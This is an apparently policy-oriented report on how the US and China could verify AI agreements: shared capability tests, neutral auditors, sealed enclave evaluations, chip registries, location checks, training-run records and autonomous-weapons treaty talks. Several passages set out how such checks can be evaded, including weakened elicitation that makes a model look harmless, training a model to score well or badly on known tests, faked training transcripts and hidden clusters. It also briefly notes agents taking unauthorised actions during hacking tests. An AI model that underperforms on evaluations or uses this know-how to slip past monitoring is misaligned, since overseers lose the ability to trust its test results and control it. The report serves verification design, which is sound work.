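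Suppose the two governments agreed that no company may release a model that can break into a simulated power company without human help. Each would then want to know whether the other country's models pass. The easiest arrangement would be a common test that each government runs on its own companies' models:

1. Technical staff agree on the simulated network, the model's tools, the number of attempts, the time limit and the scoring.
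2. Both governments run the test on the same open-weight model and compare logs until their scores match.
3. Each government tests its own companies' models, with the safeguards switched off.
4. The governments exchange scores and logs.

The third step is the weak one because each government evaluates its own companies' models. The 2024 reading test showed that a basic prompt can lower a model's score by almost ten points, so a government that wanted a model to look harmless could, without falsifying any scores, make less effort to bring out its abilities.

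The United States could check many Chinese results by downloading the open-weight models and testing them. China could not do the same with closed American models. Its testers would need access to the models without safeguards, which no public interface offers, and Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled companies from its services. The United States would therefore learn more from the arrangement than China would, and Beijing would surely notice the imbalance.

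The test itself is also hard to share. Questions about making a virus more dangerous can teach the reader which details matter, and a realistic hacking test may contain an unpatched software flaw. A developer who knows the questions can also train a model to do well or badly on them. Canada's institute, whose advice UK AISI summarises, recommends being open about an evaluation's purpose and methods but withholding sensitive test data. If technical exchanges are too risky, Sheehan suggests the two sides discuss broader approaches to testing. Those discussions wouldn't let the governments run the same test, because both would need the questions.

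### Hiring a neutral auditor

A third party could keep the test questions instead. Singapore is an obvious candidate, since its institute helped lead all three joint exercises and has tested models in English and Mandarin. Both governments would approve the auditor's staff and the standard for passing. The auditor would write the questions in secret, test each model on the developer's premises, and tell the governments only whether the model had passed. It would return to retest a model whenever the developer made a major change to it.

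This auditor would depend heavily on the companies, which would provide the computers and choose which model to present. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who controlled a test's design, but not the computers and model access, were never more than partly independent. They caution that the sample is small and that their definitions account for part of the pattern. Still, a Singaporean inspector in California or Hangzhou would face much the same problem.

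Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors compare statistical signatures of the model they tested and the one customers use, to confirm that the two are the same. This would not reveal a model that the company kept hidden, so an audit between rivals would also need checks on chips and training runs.

An auditor that knew both countries' secrets would be an attractive target for spies. American export controls may also prevent foreign staff from seeing some information. Each government could choose its own team so that one dishonest inspector could not decide the result, but more people would then know the secrets.

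### Testing inside a sealed computer

A secure facility could keep the questions and the weights from everyone except their owners. It would use secure enclaves, parts of a computer that keep data hidden even from the person operating the machine. A test might run as follows:

1. Experts from both countries inspect the testing software and agree on what it may reveal.
2. The developer loads encrypted weights, and the other country's government loads encrypted questions.
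3. The chip produces a signed record of the software it is running. Both sides check the record before they release the keys to their data.
4. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, and the software scores the answers.
5. The facility releases the result, such as a pass or a fail, and erases everything else.

Dong supports this general approach and writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and UK AISI have tried protected evaluations in enclaves on Nvidia H100 chips, but only with small systems not in commercial use.

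Since Nvidia is an American company, Beijing would have to believe that American intelligence had not tampered with the chips. Washington would be just as suspicious of Chinese ones. The governments could buy chips at random and take some apart, but they might miss a well-hidden flaw. The facility would also have to contain the agents it tested. Dong cites an August 2026 British report of 19 unauthorised actions by agents during controlled hacking tests.

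Secrecy would make honest mistakes harder to find, too. In 2024 the institutes corrected Singapore's maths score by reading one another's code and logs. A facility that released only a pass or a fail would have hidden the error, and a government whose model wrongly failed might conclude that its rival had rigged the questions. A few people from each country could review the logs in a closed room, provided they had no part in building models. Companies use similar "clean teams" when considering an acquisition. But the reviewers would see some of the secret questions, so each government would still have to trust a few people from the other country.

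The first trial should use a public model and ordinary maths problems. Both governments could work out the correct score for themselves beforehand, and a mistake by the facility would do no harm.

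## Counting and monitoring computing power

An audit covers the models a developer presents to the auditor, so a government that suspects a secret model has to look for the computers that could have trained it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why computers are easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models. Large training runs need a lot of equipment and electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Sellers can refuse to supply advanced chips. And negotiators can write the size of a training run, measured in operations, into an agreement.

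Very few companies could supply a secret AI project with the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, write that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print these chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory the chips need, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the chips themselves. Ten thousand chips fill a building, so they are also harder to hide than a stolen algorithm, which fits on a memory stick.

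Detailed proposals for monitoring AI training go back to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model. Shavit compares AI chips to uranium centrifuges, which can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material. Nuclear inspectors therefore check how a country uses its centrifuges, and Shavit wanted inspectors to do the same with chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) later divided the job into checking that each country uses its declared chips as it claims and checking that it has no large undeclared collection of chips.

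### Declarations and chip registries

An agreement would probably begin with each country declaring its data centres, the number of advanced chips in each, and their owners. A registry would then keep the list up to date. In Shavit's version, a group of governments monitors the chip factories and records every new chip under its own serial number. If a chip goes missing on its way to the buyer, the last company to hold it is responsible. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that seven included a registry. One of the seven, by Harack and colleagues (2025), also provides for inspections of chip factories.

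A registry would expose a company that had bought 50,000 chips but could show inspectors only 40,000. It would miss unregistered chips, and there could be many at the start. Epoch AI, a research group, counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, but roughly a million would still be unaccounted for.

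China also makes some AI chips at home, and these don't appear in TSMC's records. To count them, foreign inspectors would have to work in Chinese factories, and Beijing would want the same access to American ones. For TSMC's own factories, the governments might argue for months about who should sign on Taiwan's behalf, because Beijing claims the island as Chinese territory.

### Location checks

The registry records where a chip should be, and a location check tests whether it is there. A landmark server, which is a computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the reply can't have come from more than 1,000 kilometres away. Replies to several landmark servers narrow down the chip's location.

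This is cheap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates under $1 million for the chip's firmware (built-in software) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. A rudimentary prototype has worked on the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association publicly called the tracking rules in the Chip Security Act, a proposed American law, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the law, says representatives of Nvidia, an association member, told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has since said it will make some cloud providers outside the United States use its tracking technology (The Standard, *Nvidia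 faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*).

The Chip Security Act would also accept inspections or company statements as evidence of a chip's location. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate put the act into its version of the annual defence bill. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that Congress was still considering the act on 3 December 2026. The act serves American export controls and offers China nothing in return, but it would test location checks on a large scale.

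An owner can cheat by delaying the reply, which makes a chip seem farther away. A fast private cable can make a distant chip seem closer than it would over ordinary internet routes. Hackers could also take over a landmark server. A chip that is in a crate or switched off doesn't reply at all.

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that owners can route the signals through other computers. This is less serious than it sounds, because another computer can't sign the message without the chip's key, and the detour adds delay. His stronger objection is that a chip's location doesn't show how it is being used. A chip in Singapore may be running ordinary cloud services or training a model for somebody with ties to China. Under an agreement between Washington and Beijing, most chips would be where they should be, and the dispute would be about what they were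 doing.

### Satellites and electricity meters

A secret data centre still has to get rid of its heat. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that searches for data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Ten megawatts can power roughly 10,000 H100 chips.

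The difference comes from the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look odd on a building that small. With 1,000 chips, the equipment on the roof could belong to a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with an ordinary air-conditioning unit. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but they too can photograph only the outside of the building, and they need permission to fly over it.

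Electricity records can help identify data centres, which, unlike offices, draw nearly the same power day and night. Aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the United States alone has at least 137 large cryptocurrency sites. A steady 10-megawatt load therefore justifies a closer look but does not prove the site is a data centre. Ansari notes that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training runs this way. The records also come from power companies, and a government hiding a data centre could tell its power company to falsify them.

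The 10-megawatt limit rests on one small study of public images. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but they would also face governments that were trying to hide computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government could conceal 10,000 chips, and they can't rule out 100,000, though hiding that many would be difficult.

### Inspectors in the data centre

Inspectors can count the chips at a declared site and compare their serial numbers with the registry, but they can still be deceived. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, the real servers had already gone, so the men showed inspectors dummies with copied labels and serial numbers. Inspectors should therefore switch the machines on and have a sample of chips sign a message,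 as in a location check.

Video inspections cost less. Software can now generate a convincing video of a data centre that doesn't exist, so the inspector tells an employee with a camera which rack to open, or asks her to hold up a code. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners at random to send a particular chip to the nearest American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. The embassy would check the chip and send it back. This would not disrupt a data centre much, since technicians already replace broken chips. In one group of 1,056 chips, they replaced about 0.45 percent a year.

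Return requests suit American exports to Malaysia better than an agreement between rivals. Chinese and American companies would be very unlikely to send their chips to the other country's embassy. Shavit suggests a neutral inspection site, and owners could remove the storage drives before sending their servers there.

None of these visits would reveal a site that inspectors didn't know about. The IAEA learned this in Iraq, where it regularly inspected declared nuclear facilities in the 1980s but missed a secret weapons programme. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared therefore include challenge inspections, which let one party demand a visit to a suspicious site at short notice.

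### Records of training runs

An inspector who has counted every chip still doesn't know what the chips did last month. Shavit's method would find out as follows:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses it and copies the model weights in its memory. Shavit's example assumes one copy every ten days on average.
2. The chip calculates a hash of the copy, a short code that would change if anyone altered the weights. It stores the hash where the owner can't change it, and the owner keeps the weights.
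3. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and saved versions of the model. Inspectors receive only hashes of it.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the stored hashes.
5. The developer loads the matching transcript into an isolated computer that both sides trust. The computer repeats short pieces of the training to check that they produce the saved weights.
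6. The same computer checks whether the run broke a rule, such as a limit on its size, and releases only the answer.

A large run uses many chips, and a single incriminating chip is enough to expose it, so inspectors need only a sample. The chance that one randomly chosen chip holds evidence is

*q* = (*H* / *aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*fm*))

where *H* is the limit in operations, *a* the operations one chip performs in a day, *T* the length of the run in days, *C* the number of chips the company owns, *f* the number of copies a chip saves per day and *m* the number of days between inspections. To find at least one such chip with probability *p*, inspectors must examine log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*) chips over the course of the run.

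If a company has 100,000 H100s and the limit is 10^25 operations, a developer who spread the run over a year would need at least 317 chips, which makes *q* about 0.3 percent. With monthly inspections, inspectors would have to examine about 760 chips in the year, or 63 a month, for a 90 percent chance of catching the run. The calculation applies to runs of at least twice the limit, because weights saved before a run reaches the limit are not evidence of a violation.

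Shavit also estimated that catching a run of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world would take about 232 inspectors, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. With Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million chips, the same formula gives about 470 inspectors, or about 160 if the average chip is only as fast as an H100, since a run on slower chips occupies more of them. Governments that spend billions on AI can afford either number.

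The fifth step is the weak one. Repeating part of a training run never gives exactly the same weights, because small hardware errors add up, so the check has to allow some difference. Researchers have already used such tolerances to get false transcripts past earlier methods. A state might also spend more on faking the record than it spent on the run. Shavit proposes that developers commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they can't know which weights the chips will save, but this doesn't work well when a model learns from data it generates during training.

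The firmware also cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other work on the same chips, such as climate modelling. Until it can, some chips would have to be exempt, and anyone trying to cheat would try to use those. Older chips often lack the security features the method needs.

### Devices in the chip and around it

A meter in the chip could count operations as they happen, which would avoid having to reconstruct a run afterwards. Ansari describes three designs. The cheapest would adapt the performance counters that H100s already have, but engineers built these to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them through the firmware. Another would scatter about 10,000 tiny security circuits across the chip, each of which stops working when a prepaid allowance runs out. Together, the circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100.

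The most ambitious design puts a second processor beside the AI chip, inside a case that reveals or resists tampering. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) call this a flexHEG in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The second processor, called the "guarantee processor", monitors all instructions and data that enter or leave the chip and can enforce whatever rules the parties agree on. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider both building it into new chips and adding it to existing ones. Ansari warns that checking this traffic might slow the chip down, and nobody has published a measurement of how much.

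Baker and colleagues would also attach devices outside the chips. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange data, and a network tap could copy this traffic and compare it with the work the owner has declared. Sensors could measure the electricity that the chips use. If a company declares work that should need 6 megawatts but the sensors measure 9, the company would need to explain the difference. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic where a whole cluster connects to the outside world. This method doesn't require the two sides to trust the same processor, but it covers only clusters that the verifier already knows about.

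Baker and colleagues also rely on whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary espionage. These methods need little new technology and can reveal hidden sites as well as false declarations. But a Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project would take a terrible risk, and an American one could go to prison. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are.

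The following table shows how much of all this exists.

| Part | What people have built or tested | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Companies' own sales and shipping records | An international registry |
| Location checks | A rudimentary H100 prototype, and Nvidia's own technology | Tests against a government that is trying to cheat |
| Satellite detection | A program that found all sites above 10 megawatts in one sample | Reliable detection of smaller or deliberately hidden sites |
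| Recognising AI training from power, network and chip data | 95 percent accuracy on ten types of model, with cooperative users | Tests against disguised training |
| Checking training transcripts | Research methods, some of which other researchers have fooled | A method that resists a state, and computers both sides trust |
| Meters in chips | Ordinary performance counters | A working prototype that resists tampering |

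The methods in the upper rows mostly locate chips, while those in the lower rows would show what the chips were doing. Ansari finds the same pattern across 20 mechanisms and concludes that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature.

### A training run on 10,000 chips

Suppose a country secretly trains a model on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, which is about the speed of an H100. Training rarely uses a chip's full speed, so assume 40 percent. The cluster performs 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second. Over 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, it performs about 10^25 operations. With servers, networking and cooling, each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so the site draws about 14 megawatts.

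European law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations may pose a systemic risk, so this is a serious project, though far from the frontier. Epoch AI has estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, 50 times the European threshold, and newer models may well have taken more. The secret cluster would need about four years to match Grok 4. To do so in 90 days, the country would need around 160,000 chips and 225 megawatts, enough power for a small city, and a site that size would be very hard to hide from satellites.

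At 14 megawatts, the smaller project is just above the limit at which Clymer's program worked reliably. The country could divide the chips between two sites of 7 megawatts each, though it would need a fast connection between them. It could also run a thousand chips for 300 days, which would perform the same 10^25 operations but draw only 1.4 megawatts, like the site with the cooling equipment of a supermarket.

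The country would still have to obtain a thousand chips without leaving a record. Today it could, since a thousand is only a tenth of a percent of the million or so chips that might remain unaccounted for. If a registry covered every new chip from now on, hiding even a small cluster would become harder each year as the old chips broke or became obsolete.

How much this matters depends on the limit the governments choose. Four of the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared set strict limits on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The strictest, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would monitor every cluster of more than 16 H100s. Clymer's program could reliably find only clusters about 600 times that size or larger, so such a treaty would have to rely on the registry, whistleblowers and spies to find small ones. An agreement that covered only the largest runs could make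 much better use of satellites.

### Cheaper training and the cost of running models

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds a year, the project on 10,000 chips would need only about 1,100 after two years, and satellites would probably miss it. A fixed compute limit would then allow increasingly dangerous models, but lowering it would require inspectors to find smaller and smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of verification that will fail first.

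Shavit replies that society most needs time to adapt to frontier models, which will probably keep needing huge numbers of chips. Monitoring would then give governments a period in which only a few large, visible developers could build a new kind of model. This period would be useful but temporary, and governments would need a plan for when a smaller group can build one with a few hundred chips.

A limit on training also doesn't cover the compute used to run finished models. A country could train one permitted model and then run a million copies of it, or use more compute on each problem, which often improves the answers. Training and running are also getting harder to tell apart, because in reinforcement learning a model attempts a task many times and learns from the successes, so much of the training consists of running the model. Shavit suggests that the saved weights could also show which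 model a chip was running. Scher and colleagues set a separate, lower limit of 10^23 operations for further training of an existing model. Neither idea helps much once someone has stolen the weights, because many models can run on consumer chips that nobody proposes to monitor.

### Secrets and spies

A frontier data centre contains very valuable model weights, customers' private data and possibly military work. The most informative monitoring devices are also the most intrusive. A network tap captures nearly everything that passes between the chips, while an electricity meter measures only how much power they use. Most of the designs therefore use a sealed computer to analyse the data, as in the sealed tests of models. Baker and colleagues would also limit monitoring to projects that use thousands of chips for months, which would spare universities and small companies.

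The visits themselves are a risk, because inspectors and cameras can see more than they need to. The Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory, suggests a practical way to limit this risk. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the observed country could examine the plane beforehand or supply its own, and that the treaty limited the sensors' resolution. For a data centre, the host could supply the cameras and meters, and the inspectors could pick some at random to take apart. The treaty is a less encouraging model politically, since the United States left it in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021.

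A registry with addresses would also give each side an accurate list of the other's most valuable data centres, which would help it plan a cyberattack or an air strike. The governments already know where the largest sites are, so listing those adds little risk. For smaller sites, the registry could give the owner and the number of chips but keep the address sealed until inspectors chose that site.

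### Chips that a rival controls

A device that prevents prohibited uses of a chip might also let a foreign government switch the chip off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible tracking and shutdown functions in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors.

American politicians have not made the denial more persuasive. The Chip Security Act would only require that chips can be located, but Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require every advanced chip to confirm it has a valid licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). To Beijing, a data centre using such chips would seem to work only as long as Washington approved. Nvidia also sells almost nothing to Chinese data centres now, so a device in new American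 chips would be in few of the chips that the United States most wants to monitor. China would have to put similar devices in its own chips, and Washington would have to trust them.

Proponents have several answers. Shavit recommends that chipmakers publish the designs of their security circuits so that anyone can look for backdoors. This works only if the finished chip matches the published design. Baker and colleagues list checking that as an unsolved problem, and they also want several parties to approve any action that would shut chips down. Ansari proposes a more modest standard, under which inspectors must be able to detect tampering afterwards, even if the device can't prevent it. Seals on nuclear equipment work similarly.

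The simplest answer is to measure with a device that can't switch chips off, such as a power meter on the wall. Each country can build its own meter and let the other examine it. A wall meter is less precise than one in the chip, but Beijing and Washington would have much less reason to fear it.

### How long it would take

Avellar and Grunewald think governments could introduce registries, video inspections, return requests and location checks within about a year. Their estimate is for American export controls, which one government writes. Two rival governments would need longer, if only because they would have to agree on who inspects whom. Whistleblower programmes could also start early.

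Meters in chips are much further away. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and that it would take another 4 years until enough chips have them. If serious work began at the end of 2026, the meters would be in wide use between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. The whole approach is practical because a handful of companies dominate chip production, and by then they may no longer do so. Devices outside the chips might arrive sooner, because companies could fit some of them to existing equipment.

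Researchers can do much of the early work without a treaty. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western authors, argue that verification could allow the two countries to make a wider range of safety commitments. A sensible first trial would use a small cluster in each country and a harmless model. Each country's team would try to hide a forbidden training run from the other's meters and inspectors, so both governments would learn how often cheating worked before they had to rely on the monitoring.

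## Treaty limits on autonomous weapons

Governments can't limit autonomous weapons by counting chips, because the software that lets a drone choose its own target can run on a single chip inside the drone, while training a frontier model takes thousands. Since 2014 they have tried in Geneva to agree on what such weapons may attack and how much of the decision a person must make.

### In, on and out of the loop

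An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once activated, so the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Some autonomous weapons do not use AI. Many armed drones are not autonomous, because a pilot on the ground makes the decisions.

Soldiers and engineers call the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing a "loop". With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until somebody chooses the target. The crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper drone, for example, watches a video feed on the ground and decides when to fire each missile. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while somebody watches and can stop it. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a warship, works this way in its automatic mode. With a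 human out of the loop, nobody supervises the attack. Israel's Harpy drone, for example, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it.

The same weapon can move between these categories. A Phalanx crew can insist on approving each burst, while a person supervising forty drones at once may have no real chance to stop any of them.

### The American and Chinese definitions

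The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon in almost the same words as above and includes weapons that an operator can override, such as Phalanx. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against incoming missiles don't need this approval.

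In 2022, China submitted a paper to the Geneva talks that separates "unacceptable" weapons from "acceptable" ones. It lists five basic characteristics of unacceptable weapons: they are lethal, they act without human control for the whole mission, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill regardless of the target or the circumstances, and they learn new abilities beyond what people expect. A weapon seems to need all five to count as unacceptable, though the wording leaves some doubt. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them at any time and use them within the laws of war.

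The table applies both texts to the three existing weapons and two imaginary ones.

| Weapon | American directive | Chinese paper |
|---|---|---|
| Reaper | Allowed, and not autonomous | Acceptable, since a crew controls it |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Allowed without senior approval when it defends a crewed ship | Acceptable, since the crew can stop it |
| Harpy | Needs senior approval | Not unacceptable, since it attacks only radars and does not learn, but acceptable only if its user can call it off |
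| A drone that hunts anyone carrying a rifle and has a stop button | Needs senior approval | Acceptable if its users obey the laws of war |
| A drone that kills whoever it meets, learns as it goes and has no stop button | Forbidden in effect, since nobody could use it lawfully | Unacceptable |

China's category of unacceptable autonomous weapons is almost empty. No army wants a weapon that it can't stop and that may turn on its own soldiers, so China could sign a ban on such weapons without giving anything up, and could keep the Harpy drones it bought from Israel in the 1990s. The American directive covers far more weapons but lets American officials decide about each one. If the two countries agreed to ban "autonomous weapons" and each kept its own definition, the ban would hardly affect either of them. The statements in Lima and Shenzhen about keeping people in control did not settle which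 definition applies.

### The draft from Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty restricting weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. Informal expert meetings ran from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and a formal group of government experts followed. A review conference in December 2021 could not agree on limits and sent the subject back to the experts, as Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports. In 2023 the member states asked the group to write the "elements of an instrument", the contents of an agreement that might or might not become law.

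GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' working draft in December 2025, would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It would prohibit using weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, or whose effects their users cannot anticipate and limit as those laws require.

For all other autonomous weapons, states would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. A weapon could not significantly change its own mission, for instance by learning in flight. People would have to be able to switch it off in time, or it would have to disable itself. States would test weapons in realistic conditions and review them again after any important modification.

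Under this draft, an army could probably use the Harpy drone for two hours over a stretch of coast where the only radars were military. If the army sent the drone towards a city with a civilian airport and could not say which radars it would attack, the army would break the rule on anticipating effects.

The experts adopted their final text, which is not binding, by consensus in September 2026. The chairman, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, had stopped the clock on the last evening so that they could finish. The UN therefore dates the text to 4 September, although they agreed on it after midnight.

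The new definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. In den Bosch said in a session recorded by the UN that the experts had considered definitions based on purpose but not adopted them. He also distinguished a particular group of targets from a class of targets. If soldiers pick out one column of tanks and send a missile at it, they have chosen the targets. If they send a drone to look for tanks and it selects which ones to attack, the drone falls within the definition.

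Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened widely supported provisions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). To reach consensus, the experts removed references to design and development, to ethics, and to whether a weapon's behaviour is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgment, among other things.

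In the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting a week later, the French delegate listed the review of modified weapons and the limits on weapons that change their own missions as also missing. The American delegate agreed that the group had needed more time to decide when and how states should review modifications.

### Votes in New York and summits elsewhere

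The UN General Assembly cannot force progress in the Geneva talks, but its votes show how isolated the opponents are. When its disarmament committee approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023, the United States voted in favour. Russia and India were among the five countries that voted against it, and China was among the eight that abstained, according to the UN. The full Assembly passed the resolution that December by 152 votes to 4.

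A second resolution passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) names the three opponents as Belarus, North Korea and Russia. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports that the resolution arranged consultations in New York but did not start treaty negotiations, because a few states, "notably the United States", vigorously opposed them.

In 2025 the United States moved from resisting negotiations to joining Russia in voting against the third resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed by 164 votes to 6, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). It also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one the year before. American diplomats said the text risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's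 *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In October 2026, 163 states in the disarmament committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in February 2023. Both the United States and China endorsed the first summit's general call to action. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed plan, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not. None of these texts was binding, so fear of a treaty can't fully explain the falling support.

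### The November conference

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had asked states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, was the last realistic chance to meet that deadline.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open treaty negotiations. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Russia's procedural objections also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, and the states never carried out the formal review of the convention that they had come for.

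After talks that ran past four in the morning on 21 November, nations gave the experts two more years. The group will develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding. Guterres has therefore missed his deadline, and he leaves office at the end of the year. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The campaigner Beatrice Fihn called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years" in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

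Nakamitsu has a point, because the experts were previously asked only to formulate elements and are now asked to elaborate an instrument. But the governments that objected to binding rules in November can object again in 2028.

China has said the least of the three big military powers. In September its delegate supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. This position commits China to very little, and China can leave the blocking to the United States and Russia. The American delegate asked for more sessions each year, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how each country applies the law. India wanted time for deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. Türkiye joined the September consensus but said the text must not become the basis for a binding treaty.

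### Whether the world needs new law

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't predict. The ICRC writes in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that it finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of illegal killings. A soldier who is surrendering, or too badly wounded to fight, may look to a sensor much like one who is still fighting. The ICRC also fears that armed groups would acquire such weapons and that police forces would use them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, Austria and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots also support a treaty.

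Russia replied at the September meeting that autonomous weapons have great advantages and can reduce harm in war. This could be true of a drone that attacks a tank more accurately than an artillery crew would. But accuracy does not help if the drone has chosen the wrong person, for example by mistaking a man's shovel for a rifle.

The United States and Russia also argue that existing law is enough. It already forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate weapons, whether a person or a computer aims them. Russia also wants each state to decide how people should control its weapons. Supporters of new rules answer that existing law places duties on states and people, not on machines, which may leave nobody accountable for a machine's mistake. In den Bosch described this argument in a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

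The accountability argument for new law is weaker than it sounds, because a court can still ask whether the commander should have sent the weapon. The better argument is that a simple prohibition is easier to apply than a general principle. Existing law requires a commander to judge whether a particular drone will distinguish fighters from civilians in a particular village. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would settle that question before the war. By that standard, the September text would achieve little even as a binding treaty, because it mostly restates existing law and contains no such ban.

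Military planners make a different case, based on speed. A missile that appears over the horizon 25 kilometres from a ship and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in about 83 seconds. If several come at once, a crew can't approve each shot in time. An enemy can also jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish the attack alone is harder to defeat. In 2023 the Pentagon started a programme called Replicator to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, partly to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles.

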